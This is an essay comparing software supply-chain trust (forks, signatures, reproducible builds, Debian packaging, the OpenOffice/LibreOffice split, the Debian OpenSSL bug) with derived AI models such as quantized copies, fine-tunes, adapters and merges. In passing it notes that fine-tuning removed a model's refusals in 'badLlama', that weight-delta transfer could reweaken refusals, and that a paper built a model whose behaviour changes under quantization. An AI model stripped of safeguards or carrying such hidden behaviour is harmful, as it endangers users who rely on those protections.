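# Open-source forks, package signing and reproducible builds as precedents for trusting derived AI models

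## What forks, packages and fine-tuned models inherit

Open-source software is published with its source code, which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Most people who run it install a copy that someone other than its authors has compiled, patched or repackaged, and that copy may differ from the original by accident or by design. Over several decades, programmers have developed ways to decide how much to trust a copy based on where it came from. They sign files, keep track of who maintains what, read each other's changes, and rebuild programs to see whether they get the same result.

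AI models now circulate in a similar way. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish models for anyone to download, and other people alter them and publish the results, mostly on the website of the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025. Counts of how many derive from another model vary. For Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face figure of 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 200 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Part of the gap probably arises because "derivative" can mean anything from a copy in a new file format to a model with a different purpose and no safeguards.

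### Source code, binaries and the people who pass them on

Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read and edit, such as a line telling a program to refuse anyone under 18. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. The file that starts the Firefox browser on a laptop is a binary, and hardly any Firefox users have compiled it themselves. Compiling removes much of what helps people read the code. Specialists can work backwards from a binary, but Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* describes this as extremely slow even for experts and impractical as a routine check.

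An upstream project is one from which another project, its derivative, is made. Ubuntu's *Upstream and downstream* gives the example of the operating system Debian, which is upstream of Ubuntu, and both are upstream of Kubuntu, a variant of Ubuntu. Ubuntu's maintainers call a change they make to a Debian package a delta, and they try to send their deltas back to Debian. Each delta they keep makes more work for them, because the next Debian update may conflict with it and someone then has to reconcile the two. Debian also tests the changes it accepts, and its users scrutinize them.

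A fork is a separately run continuation of a project that starts from a copy of its code, as LibreOffice started from the code of OpenOffice.org. A distribution is an organisation that collects, patches, builds and ships other projects' software as one system, as Debian does. Packagers prepare each program for users to install. Debian has both source packages and binary packages, and the binary packages hold the executables, configuration files and documentation. The people running a fork decide how the program develops, while a packager mostly follows the original project and keeps local changes small.

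Two cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures, recur throughout. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A user who downloads an installer can compute its hash and compare it with the one on the project's website. A signature is a cryptographic statement by the holder of a particular key or identity, vouching for a particular hash. Windows, for example, reads the signature on a newly downloaded program and shows the user the publisher's name. Educated Guesswork points out that the operating system can identify who signed a program but cannot determine who should have signed it. An attacker with a valid certificate can therefore sign malware that passes the check.

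A signature also doesn't show how a file was made. Software developers use attestations and reproducible builds for that. An attestation is a signed record of how, where and from what inputs a file was made. A build is reproducible, as defined in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, when any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. People usually check this by comparing hashes. If an independent rebuild produces the same file, people who cannot read a binary can rely on those who reviewed the source, because the file they run corresponds to that source.

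### How people make one model from another

A trained model is mostly a file of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training program sets the weights by running data through the model, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this a very large number of times. Anyone with the finished weights and a program that does the arithmetic can run the model. Recreating the weights requires the training data, code and settings, and users increasingly download models that come without these. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

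Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds of derivative: quantized models, fine-tunes, adapters and merges. The uploader names the base model, from which the new one derives, in a field on the model card (the page describing the new model). The site then infers which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader specifies it. Lineage on the site therefore starts with the uploader's own claim.

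Conversion, the mildest change, is not among the four. It rewrites the same numbers in another file format so that a different program can load them, much like plain repackaging of software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, whereas training does not. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, excludes re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on one's own machine, from its count of derivatives.

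Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Weights commonly take up 16 bits each, so a model with 7 billion of them fills about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, it fills about 4 gigabytes. A typical tool divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a short code for a nearby multiple of the scale. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4 if the tool rounds to the nearest multiple and 0.3 if it rounds toward zero.

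A quantized copy of a model is like a distribution's binary package. Someone other than the author mechanically processes a release to suit users with particular machines, without intending to change what it does. Many people now also get models from these repackagers, as they get software from a distribution. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025, excluding models more than a year old.

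Quantization differs from compiling in two ways, though. Its input is already a file that nobody can read as a program, so it is closer to adapting a binary for another processor than to compiling source. It also discards information, whereas a compiler is supposed to preserve what the program does. Hugging Face advises uploaders to keep quantized versions in a separate repository and to document differences in performance. These are usually modest, but they depend on the quantization method. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) took a model with about 120 billion weights, trained it further in a way meant to prepare it for quantization, and then quantized the result under two rounding rules. On one dataset, the model scored 95.6 with rounding to nearest and 9.1 with rounding toward zero. The case was constructed for the paper, which reports no instance of anyone shipping it; tools with similar rounding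 rules differed by only about a point. Still, "a 4-bit copy of model X" can refer to different files that behave differently.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, and it can change every weight. A developer might fine-tune a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals to write lyrics in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, as it did in "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama. The obvious software counterpart is a patched fork, in which somebody takes the upstream work, changes its behaviour and releases it under a new name.

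Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, reject that comparison. In their view, the developers of a real fork have full control over its development. Apple could build its Darwin operating system on earlier open-source work because it had the source code as well as the compiled programs. A fine-tuner who has only weights cannot retrain the model from the beginning or change its basic design, so no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Nor can the fine-tuner recover the training data from the weights, because training compresses the data and loses information. When the upstream developer releases a better model, the fine-tuner has to repeat the fine-tuning.

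This is a good argument about independence, and it puts most fine-tunes closer to a patch on a binary whose source the patcher never had. It is weaker for models whose developers publish their training data, since an outsider with enough computing power could retrain those. It also does not help a user decide whether to install a fine-tune. As with a fork, the user needs to know what its maker changed, whether or not that maker could have built the next generation.

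An adapter fine-tunes a model without changing the base model's weights. The usual method, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The serving program adds their product to *W*, so the model computes with *W + BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* and *A* of width 8 together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Like a software plug-in or patch file, an adapter is small and useless alone. It needs the exact base model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that its behaviour is undefined on any other version. A package manager can refuse to install a plug-in with the wrong version of its host program, but they found no comparable mechanism that enforces the match between adapter and base.

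Merging combines several models into one without any training. The simplest method is averaging, where each weight in the new model is, for example, the mean of the corresponding weights in two parents. Tools for merging code flag places where two sets of changes conflict, but averaging always produces a model, whether or not it is any good. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, is the loosest form of derivation, since the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. The closest equivalent in software is probably a program written from scratch to behave like an existing one.

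Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the difference between merged or distilled models, which have several parents, and software builds, which they describe as having one. Their own measurements trace 48 open-source projects to 11,508 packages that those projects depend on, so a program also has many ancestors. However, package managers list most of a program's ancestors. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

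People also make these changes to models that have already been modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the labels on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct children were quantized copies, and every later generation came from two of its five fine-tunes. Model cards further down the trees were shorter and contained more automatically generated text, and some derivatives had licences that differed from the upstream terms.

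### Symbolic and trained artifacts

These loose fits stem from a distinction that Cesarano and Monperrus draw between two kinds of file. Symbolic artifacts, such as programs, training scripts and configuration files, specify behaviour through explicit logic, so a person can infer that behaviour by inspecting the contents or can regenerate the file from source. Trained artifacts, which include weights, adapters, merges and quantized copies, hold their behaviour in learned numbers, and nobody can infer it by inspection alone. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore conclude that software tools can compare, audit and hash-verify symbolic artifacts but not trained ones.

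A hash identifies a file of weights as well as it identifies any other file, but on their account it cannot tie the weights to the process that supposedly made them. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order affect the result slightly. These differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs that follow the same procedure faithfully produce different weights, and a mismatch between their hashes would not be evidence of tampering.

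The line between software and trained artifacts is less sharp than the definitions suggest. "Can infer" overstates what reviewers can learn from reading code. Educated Guesswork notes that reviewers look at practically every line that goes into Chrome and Firefox, yet both browsers still ship with vulnerabilities the reviewers missed. A quantized copy also counts as a trained artifact, even though the step that produced it may be repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus account for this by proposing ordinary hash checks for the repeatable steps and attestations for the training itself. How little people can learn from inspecting weights, and how hard it is to repeat training, are empirical questions.

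### What a user needs to know about a derivative

Software practice suggests six questions that are worth keeping separate, because the answer to one can be good while the answer to another is terrible. For example, a correctly signed program may be malicious, and a reproducible build may reproduce a flaw.

| Question | Practice in software |
|---|---|
| Who released it? | The user checks the signature against a key or identity they already trust |
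| Is the file unaltered? | The user computes its hash and compares it with the one the publisher signed |
| Does it come from the stated source? | Independent parties rebuild it and compare hashes, or the builder supplies an attestation |
| What did its maker change? | Reviewers read the differences between the upstream source and the derivative's |
| Does it hide anything? | Reviewers audit the source, and testers run the program and watch what it does |
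| Who will repair it? | Maintainers take bug reports, publish fixes and exchange them with upstream |

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator from which other people had made many models. The Observatory recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

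## Choosing between a project and its fork

When a project splits, its users have to choose a side before they know which group will keep repairing the software. The free office suite OpenOffice.org, which split in 2010 and 2011, is a useful example because both groups started with nearly the same code and still publish releases. One group got the OpenOffice name, while most of the outside developers joined the other, which called its version LibreOffice.

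This was only loosely a natural experiment, because the developers chose which group to join and the two groups publish under different licences, which limits what each can borrow from the other. But both groups inherited the flaws in the older code, so it is fair to compare how long each took to fix them.

### How OpenOffice.org split

Sun Microsystems bought the maker of the StarOffice office suite in 1999, published the suite's source code in 2000 and released OpenOffice.org 1.0 in 2002. Sun kept selling StarOffice, which it built from the same code, and required outside contributors to sign an agreement giving Sun joint ownership of what they wrote. Contributors complained that Sun was slow to accept their changes and that the suite was hard to build on Linux.

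In 2003 programmers led by Michael Meeks at Ximian, a Linux software company, began collecting changes to OpenOffice.org that Sun had not accepted. A packager could take Sun's source, apply Ximian's patches and compile the result. Novell, which had bought Ximian, turned the patches into a separate product called Go-oo in October 2007. Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE shipped versions built from Go-oo instead of Sun's unmodified code, so many Linux users were running a derivative of OpenOffice.org before the well-known split.

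Go-oo was between a packager's version and a fork. It depended on Sun for most of its code, and its releases usually followed Sun's by a couple of days. Some free-software users distrusted it because Novell had signed a partnership with Microsoft in 2006, and they worried about patents on the Microsoft technologies that Go-oo supported.

Oracle bought Sun in January 2010 and cut the number of developers working on the suite. On 28 September 2010 a group of contributors announced The Document Foundation and released a copy of OpenOffice.org that included Go-oo's patches. They called it LibreOffice, a name they hoped would be temporary, and invited Oracle to join the foundation and donate the OpenOffice.org brand. Oracle instead asked members of the project's Community Council who had joined the foundation to resign, which left only Oracle employees on the council. Most of the outside developers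 moved to LibreOffice, as did most Linux distributions after its first full release in January 2011. Oracle's own distribution, Oracle Linux, switched in 2012.

Oracle stopped developing OpenOffice.org in April 2011 and laid off the team. In June it gave the code and trademarks to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. IBM, which had contractual rights to the code and preferred Apache's licence, supplied many of the new project's developers. Apache OpenOffice published its first release, version 3.4, in May 2012. By then, users who had stayed with the OpenOffice name had gone almost 16 months without a new version.

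From the change of licence onwards, code could move only from OpenOffice to LibreOffice. Apache's licence allows other projects to reuse its code under stricter terms. LibreOffice's licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share certain changes on the same terms, and Apache does not accept code with that requirement into its releases. LibreOffice could therefore use code that IBM donated to Apache to help blind users' screen readers work with the suite. LibreOffice released it first, in January 2014, and it reached OpenOffice users three months later.

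OpenOffice's supporters resented this. A reader comment on the news site LWN (NYKevin, *An open letter to Apache OpenOffice*, 2020) quotes one of them asking The Document Foundation to publish its changes under both licences, and replies that LibreOffice's existing licence rules this out. The licence does not stop an OpenOffice developer from reading about a flaw in LibreOffice and writing a separate fix, but someone needs the time to write it.

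### Repairs after the split

LWN counted 16 developers who changed OpenOffice's code in the year to March 2015, and 268 who changed LibreOffice's. The four most active OpenOffice developers worked for IBM, which had already ended its official participation. Between October 2014 and July 2015 OpenOffice had no release manager, the person who assembles and publishes a new version. A flaw made public in April 2015 could let a malicious document run code on the reader's computer. Apache had nobody available to release a corrected version, so it published a workaround and left the flawed version up for download until October.

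The version that finally replaced it had a different known flaw, which went unfixed for nearly a year. In September 2016 Dennis Hamilton, who chaired the project's management committee, started a discussion about shutting OpenOffice down. Patricia Shanahan, who had managed that year's release, later worried about sending millions of users changes that had "only been seriously examined by one programmer", even if she was that programmer.

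Public catalogues give each security flaw a CVE number, so readers can trace the same flaw through OpenOffice and LibreOffice. CVE-2021-33035 allowed a malicious database file to run code. The person who found it told Apache in early May 2021, the details became public in September, and OpenOffice 4.1.11 fixed it in October. LibreOffice had fixed it in 2014, so for about seven years anyone, including attackers, could have found the flaw in OpenOffice by comparing the two code bases.

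LibreOffice fixed a milder flaw in May 2023, but OpenOffice did not fix it until November 2025. Documents can contain "floating frames", which display the contents of another file, and OpenOffice loaded these from outside sources without asking the user's permission. Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64401* identifies this as the flaw that LibreOffice had reported as CVE-2023-2255. The same OpenOffice release fixed a second flaw, which could leak system configuration data. LibreOffice had already reported that flaw too, according to Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64407*. Apache rated both flaws as moderate and knew of no attacks using them. It also warned that the old OpenOffice.org versions might be affected, as one would expect if both suites had inherited the flaws.

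Apache's security team was open about the delays. In October 2024 it rated OpenOffice's security "amber", with three issues more than a year old. It raised the rating to "red" in July 2025. In March 2026, after the November release, it raised the rating to "red" again because more flaws had gone unrepaired for over a year.

Another shared flaw became public in October 2026. The Hacker News' *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings* (2026) reports that a malicious spreadsheet could make either suite run Java code if the user had Java enabled, and that LibreOffice had fixed this. *「LibreOffice」で6件の脆弱性修正、「Apache OpenOffice」共通の問題にも先んじて対処* (2026), from the Japanese software site 窓の杜, adds that LibreOffice 26.8 had included the fixes since its first version, so people who had updated over the summer were safe before the announcement. OpenOffice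 4.1.17, released on 14 October, fixed 13 flaws, including a critical one in the component that connects the suite to Java, according to OpenNET's *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода* (2026).

These cases all favour LibreOffice, but a fair comparison would also count the flaws each group has added since the split. LibreOffice changes much faster, so it has more chances to add new ones. In 2019, for example, researchers found that documents could run code through LibreLogo, a drawing tool bundled with LibreOffice. The two groups sometimes cooperate. When the Apache Software Foundation announced OpenOffice 4.1.11, it said it would disclose three flaws in coordination with The Document Foundation. OpenOffice mostly lacked people to write and release the fixes.

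### The 2026 dispute over LibreOffice

LibreOffice's developers had a serious dispute of their own in 2026, involving Collabora. The company took over SUSE's LibreOffice business and team in 2013 and sells products based on the suite, including an online version. Michael Meeks, who had led the patch set that became Go-oo, works there. Brockmeier (2026), in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation*, reports that 47 Collabora employees wrote 43% of the patches to LibreOffice over the 12 months before April 2026. Eight developers employed by The Document Foundation wrote another 37%.

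That spring the foundation revoked the membership of about 30 people who worked for Collabora or had contracts with it. They could no longer vote for the foundation's board, which decides how to spend its money, but they could still contribute code. The foundation relied on a bylaw that its board had passed in January by five votes to one. The bylaw requires members to resign if their employer is involved in a certain kind of legal claim with the foundation. If they refuse, a committee can remove them and bar them from reapplying for at least three years.

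In the foundation's first public reply, which It's FOSS's *LibreOffice Drama* covered, Italo Vignoli pointed to the new bylaws and to past cases in which people had put their employers' interests first. He later wrote that earlier boards had awarded paid development work to companies then represented on the board, and had let companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free to sell the suite in Apple's and Microsoft's app stores. The foundation's lawyers concluded that these decisions were incorrect under non-profit law. Vignoli said that audits in 2023 and 2024 had raised and then confirmed concerns, and that a third had gone well because of measures such as the removals. The foundation has not published the audits.

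Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers* calls the removals guilt by association. Seven of the top ten contributors to the core code, excluding release engineers, worked for Collabora, and most of those removed had never sat on the board. By Collabora's account, no Collabora employee had been a director for more than two years, and the third audit ended before the removals and did not mention them. It also argues that earlier directors followed the legal advice of the time, which later changed. Collabora sees a commercial and political motive. The foundation had revived its own online suite, which would compete with Collabora's, and had not held the board election due before the directors' terms ended in February 2026.

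Brockmeier concludes that the foundation had real problems to address, but that it is unclear whether it needed to remove everyone connected with Collabora. The published evidence seems to support this. A conflict of interest among a few former directors is a stronger reason to keep bidders out of contract decisions than to take the vote away from a programmer who has never made one.

Collabora responded by moving its version of the code to its own server. It announced a smaller office suite without Java or a database program, and said it would contribute to LibreOffice only where that made sense. Collabora counted 3,280 changes from 65 contributors on the new server in just over two months. Meanwhile, the foundation hired more programmers. *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026) reports that foundation staff wrote 41% of the changes to LibreOffice between October 2025 and September 2026,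 volunteers 22%, and seven companies together 37%. In the earlier count, Collabora alone had 43%. The two periods overlap by about six months, so the drop since April is probably larger than it looks.

But the two sides have not fully separated. Collabora says its engineers fixed two of the four security flaws reported in LibreOffice's code in 2025, and the foundation still depends on some of the same people. LibreOffice's *Security Advisories* lists several flaws announced on 16 November 2026, at least two of which Anthropic found using AI agents to study open-source projects. Caolán McNamara of Collabora wrote the fixes for those two. Collabora names him among the founders who are no longer members of the foundation.

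### What users were trusting

Some OpenOffice users probably chose it for its name. Downloads peaked at almost 148,000 a day in 2013, two years after most distributions had dropped it, and were still about 50,000 a day in 2019 and 2020, or roughly 18 million a year. LibreOffice eventually built a large audience under its new name. *LibreOffice Downloads Hit an All-Time High in 2025* (Linuxiac, 2026) gives 44.8 million downloads for that year, and *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026) reports 9.4 million for version 26.8 in its first eight weeks. These counts understate LibreOffice's use because they generally miss people who got it with their Linux distribution. Even so, millions of people kept installing OpenOffice while its own foundation was publicly warning about its security.

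Users could tell from the OpenOffice trademark who had the legal right to use the name, but not that most of the developers had left. Following the developers would have worked better in 2010, when most of the outside contributors moved to the same project. It would help less in 2026, because Collabora's programmers and the foundation's own staff have each done a large share of recent work, and some people contribute to both versions.

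Good procedures were not enough either. Apache publishes its source code, explains its flaws in public and rates its own projects harshly when they fall behind. Apache OpenOffice's (2025) announcement of version 4.1.16 also includes instructions for checking that a download has not been altered. A user who ran that check on the previous version in the summer of 2025 would have confirmed that the copy was genuine, but it would still have contained a flaw that LibreOffice had fixed two years earlier.

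For someone choosing an office suite, the project's capacity to repair its software mattered most. Users couldn't know repair times in advance, but there were useful early signs. By the end of 2011 they could see which group was publishing releases and which one the distributions had chosen. By 2015 the number of active developers on each project made the difference in repair capacity obvious. The distributions' choice was particularly informative because their packagers have to deal with a project's bugs.

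LibreOffice also shows why the right to fork matters. Its founders did not need Oracle's permission, servers or staff, because they had the source code and could compile the whole suite. The name was the only important thing they could not take. If the foundation and Collabora stop cooperating entirely, each can still build and repair its own version.

### What a fine-tuner can take over

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete working copy that the original developer cannot switch off. They usually don't get the training data and code, which is why Nobel and colleagues deny that fine-tunes are true forks. People disagree about what should count as a model's source, but a practical test is whether a new group could take over development, as LibreOffice's founders did, if the original developer stopped work.

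A new group could only partly maintain most AI models. It could keep distributing the weights, fine-tune them further and correct some bad behaviour. For example, if a model often recommends a medicine that doctors have stopped using, the group could train it on newer advice and test whether its answers improve. But without the original training data, the group may not be able to find out why the model learned the bad advice.

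If the maker of a fine-tune has kept the training data and settings, repeating the work on a newer base model may cost little compared with training the base. If the maker has disappeared and never published them, a user with only the finished weights cannot repeat the fine-tuning. A user of an abandoned code fork can at least hire a programmer to read the code and continue developing it.

A fine-tune's name can also mislead. LibreOffice had to give up the OpenOffice name, but people who upload fine-tunes often include the base model's name in the title. "Llama" in a model's name suggests that it started from Meta's weights, but it doesn't mean that Meta has tested the changes or will fix them. It is more useful for a user who expects to depend on a fine-tune for years to know whether its maker has published the data and has already moved an earlier version to a new base model.

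### Moving a fine-tune to a new base model

Programmers combine upstream fixes with their own changes through a three-way merge. The merging tool compares each side with the last version they shared and applies both sets of changes. A person has to resolve any conflict where both sides edited the same lines. If upstream fixes a function that the fork has never touched, the merge applies exactly that fix to the fork.

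The standard way to update a fine-tune is to train it again on the new base. Several researchers have tested a shortcut that resembles a three-way merge. They subtract the old base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and add the difference to the new base:

*W*(new fine-tune) = *W*(new base) + [*W*(old fine-tune) − *W*(old base)]

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the old base, 0.53 in the fine-tune and 0.46 in the new base. Fine-tuning added 0.03, so the updated weight is 0.49. The program does this for every weight. The method needs no training data, which makes it attractive for abandoned fine-tunes. In its simple form, it needs the old and new bases to have the same design, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

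Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the difference between Meta's Llama 3.0 8B base model and the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and added it to the newer Llama 3.1 8B base. Without further training, the new base's score rose by 46.9 percentage points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and by 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The resulting model surpassed Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B.

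A second experiment was closer to the situation of an outside fine-tuner. Lin and colleagues trained the instruction-following Llama 3.0 on data in particular languages and added the resulting change in weights to the instruction-following Llama 3.1. The resulting models scored higher than the unmodified Llama 3.1 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 4.7 points in Malagasy and 15.5 points in Turkish. They were also better starting points for more fine-tuning, so a developer who still has the data can transfer the old changes first and save some of the work.

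Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with larger models in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They transferred the instruction training of Llama 3 70B to the Llama 3.1 70B base, and the combined model reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1.

The method has an important limit. In controlled experiments with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, Lin and colleagues found that transfer worked best when the old and new models were "linearly connected". Roughly, this means that one can move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without passing through much worse models. Checkpoints from the same training run may well meet this condition, but models that a company trained separately from the beginning often won't, even if it sells them under the same name with consecutive version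 numbers.

One reason is that networks can store the same calculation in different orders. Swapping two internal units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged but moves its weights to different places in the file. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) therefore rearranges the fine-tuning difference to match the new model before adding it. The paper reports successful transfers on image and text tasks without any training or data. This makes the approach more widely usable, but the two models must still have closely matching designs.

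These results weaken the claim that a fine-tuner must always start again when a new base comes out, but updating a model is still less dependable than merging code. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so there may be no untouched part of the model where an upstream correction survives exactly. Adding the old fine-tuning changes to the new base also produces no warning when they conflict with upstream's changes. If upstream has trained the new base to refuse a dangerous request and the old fine-tuning had weakened refusals, the transfer could weaken them again, and higher scores in Turkish or programming would not reveal this. A developer would have to test the specific behaviour that upstream corrected, both before and after the transfer.

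### When upstream corrects or withdraws a model

When a Linux distribution fixes a shared library, the programs that use it normally load the fixed version the next time they start. Most derived models contain their own copy of the weights, so a fix to the base model doesn't reach them until someone makes new versions of them.

| Derivative | If upstream corrects the base model | If upstream withdraws it |
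|---|---|---|
| Converted or quantized copy | Someone must convert or quantize the corrected weights | Copies that people already have still work |
| Full fine-tune | Its maker must repeat the fine-tuning or transfer the difference | Copies that people already have still work |
| Adapter | Its maker must retrain it, or at least test it on the corrected base | Users need a surviving copy of the exact base |
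| Merge | Its maker must merge again, using corrected versions of the affected parents | Copies that people already have still work |

Even a simple correction can require many people to act. In spring 2024 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, corrected how it split text into pieces for Llama 3 and several other models. The correction relied on a label missing from existing GGUF files. When users loaded an older file, the program warned that output would be worse and suggested generating the file again. The weights were fine, and anyone with the original model could repeat the conversion, but every group that had published a converted copy had to replace it.

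Corrections to weights are harder to pass on, especially through several generations of models. If IBM corrected a flaw in Granite 3.1, the people who had fine-tuned it would need to update their models before others could update the models derived from those. A developer who had stopped maintaining their model could delay everyone further down the chain, unless someone managed to transfer the weight differences without that developer's help.

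The LAION-5B case shows the limits of correcting only the source. In August 2024, eight months after the Stanford Internet Observatory's report, LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset. This helped people who were about to train new models, but it did not change Stable Diffusion or any other model already trained on the old version.

In the same month Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working. Other users soon uploaded copies elsewhere, and people could fix their programs by changing the address. Adapters for version 1.5 still worked with those copies, and complete fine-tunes did not depend on Runway's page.

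## Judging those who repackage other people's work

The people who re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway deleted it kept a lot of software working, but most of their users knew nothing about them. Linux distributions have had decades to work out who may package software and what to do when a packager makes a mistake. Debian's system is the easiest to study because its rules and most of the arguments about them are public.

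### How Debian admits packagers

Because Debian's packagers live all over the world and rarely meet, the project identifies them by cryptographic keys. Anyone can create a key in any name, so Debian's *Step 2* requires two existing members to meet each applicant in person, check a passport or other ID, and sign the applicant's key. Debian Wiki's *Identification of the Applicant* allows pseudonyms in some circumstances and asks for only one signature on the key of anyone applying for the more limited role of Debian Maintainer.

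A key signature establishes very little about a person. *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005) describes how the signer compares a face with a photo and the name on the ID with the name on the key. Debian judges skill and intentions separately from identity. Applicants first contribute for a while, and a developer who has worked with them must recommend them. An application manager then tests their knowledge of Debian Policy, the written rules for packages, and sends a report with full logs of the discussion to the people who decide. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, the account managers finally add the new member's key to the keyring, the collection of keys that Debian trusts. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* justifies this process by noting that over 1,000 people work on Debian and that important systems depend on it.

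Debian Developers with upload rights are full members who can upload any package. A Debian Maintainer can upload only the packages for which a developer has given permission. Everyone else needs a sponsor, a developer who reviews the package, builds it, signs it and uploads it. Debian's *Beyond Packaging* gives sponsors a long checklist. They should confirm that the upstream source matches what upstream published, ask whether each change to it is justified, and try installing and removing the program. For an update, they compare the old and new versions and must understand every change. The sponsor is responsible for the upload, but the packager's name stays on the package so that bug reports reach the person who did the work.

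Debian package sponsors are scarce. In *Can Debian Maintainers sponsor packages* (2025), a packager asked whether a Debian Maintainer could help review software for AMD graphics processors, because the team had too few developers to do it. Debian's rules don't allow this. In *Debian package sponsoring guidelines*, Bernat expected packagers to commit to at least three years of maintenance if their package reached a stable release. He stopped sponsoring new packages in May 2026 for lack of time.

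Debian also keeps track of packagers after admitting them. Anyone can read and file bug reports, and a security team publishes advisories about serious flaws. If a maintainer seems to have disappeared, other members write to them, send a reminder after about two weeks, and after a month can start arranging for someone else to take over the package. Developers who repeatedly ignore the rules can lose their membership. But developers don't normally need approval to upload changes to their own packages, and Debian's worst known security flaw came from such a change.

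### The patch that made keys guessable

Many programs use the OpenSSL library to create secret keys, such as those that let people log in to a server over ssh. The keys are secret only if OpenSSL starts from unpredictable data, which it gathers from the operating system and mixes together.

In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was producing warnings about OpenSSL. Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines of code. He asked on OpenSSL's development mailing list whether he could remove them, and admitted he didn't know what effect this would have. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied in favour of removing them if it helped with debugging. Removing one line was harmless, but the other mixed in the unpredictable data. The patched version entered Debian on 17 September 2006.

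After that, the main thing that varied between runs was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. Debian's process IDs went up to 32,767, so each kind of computer could produce only 32,767 different keys of a particular type and size. The Debian Wiki lists three relevant kinds of computer, which makes 98,301 possibilities in all. A generator that starts from 128 unpredictable bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that attackers could make every weak key in advance within hours or days. They could then look up the one they needed.

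Nobody reported the Debian OpenSSL bug for almost 20 months. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is by someone who noticed it nearly a year before its disclosure and didn't report it. Luciano Bello, who did report it, apparently needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. The output of any single run looked perfectly random. Russ Cox wrote in the comments on his *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008) that he could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the flaw.

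On 13 May 2008, Debian published the advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008). Installing the corrected library did not replace existing keys, some of which were on machines that had never run Debian. Debian therefore released lists of weak keys and changed its ssh server to reject them. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of those were still using them. In early 2024, Böck still found weak keys in hundreds of email-signing setups, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub (*The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, 2024). The keys kept the fault after the library was fixed, just as a fine-tuned model keeps a fault after its base model is fixed.

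Edge (2008) argues in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* that Roeckx should have submitted the patch to OpenSSL, whose developers would probably have rejected it. One of them, Ben Laurie, complained that Roeckx had written to the wrong mailing list, although OpenSSL's website described that list as the place to discuss the library's development. Cox blames the process more than the people, and thinks a proper review of the file before and after the change would likely have exposed the mistake. That seems right, since Roeckx had asked the people who were supposed to understand the code. Better identity checks would not have helped, because Debian knew who he was.

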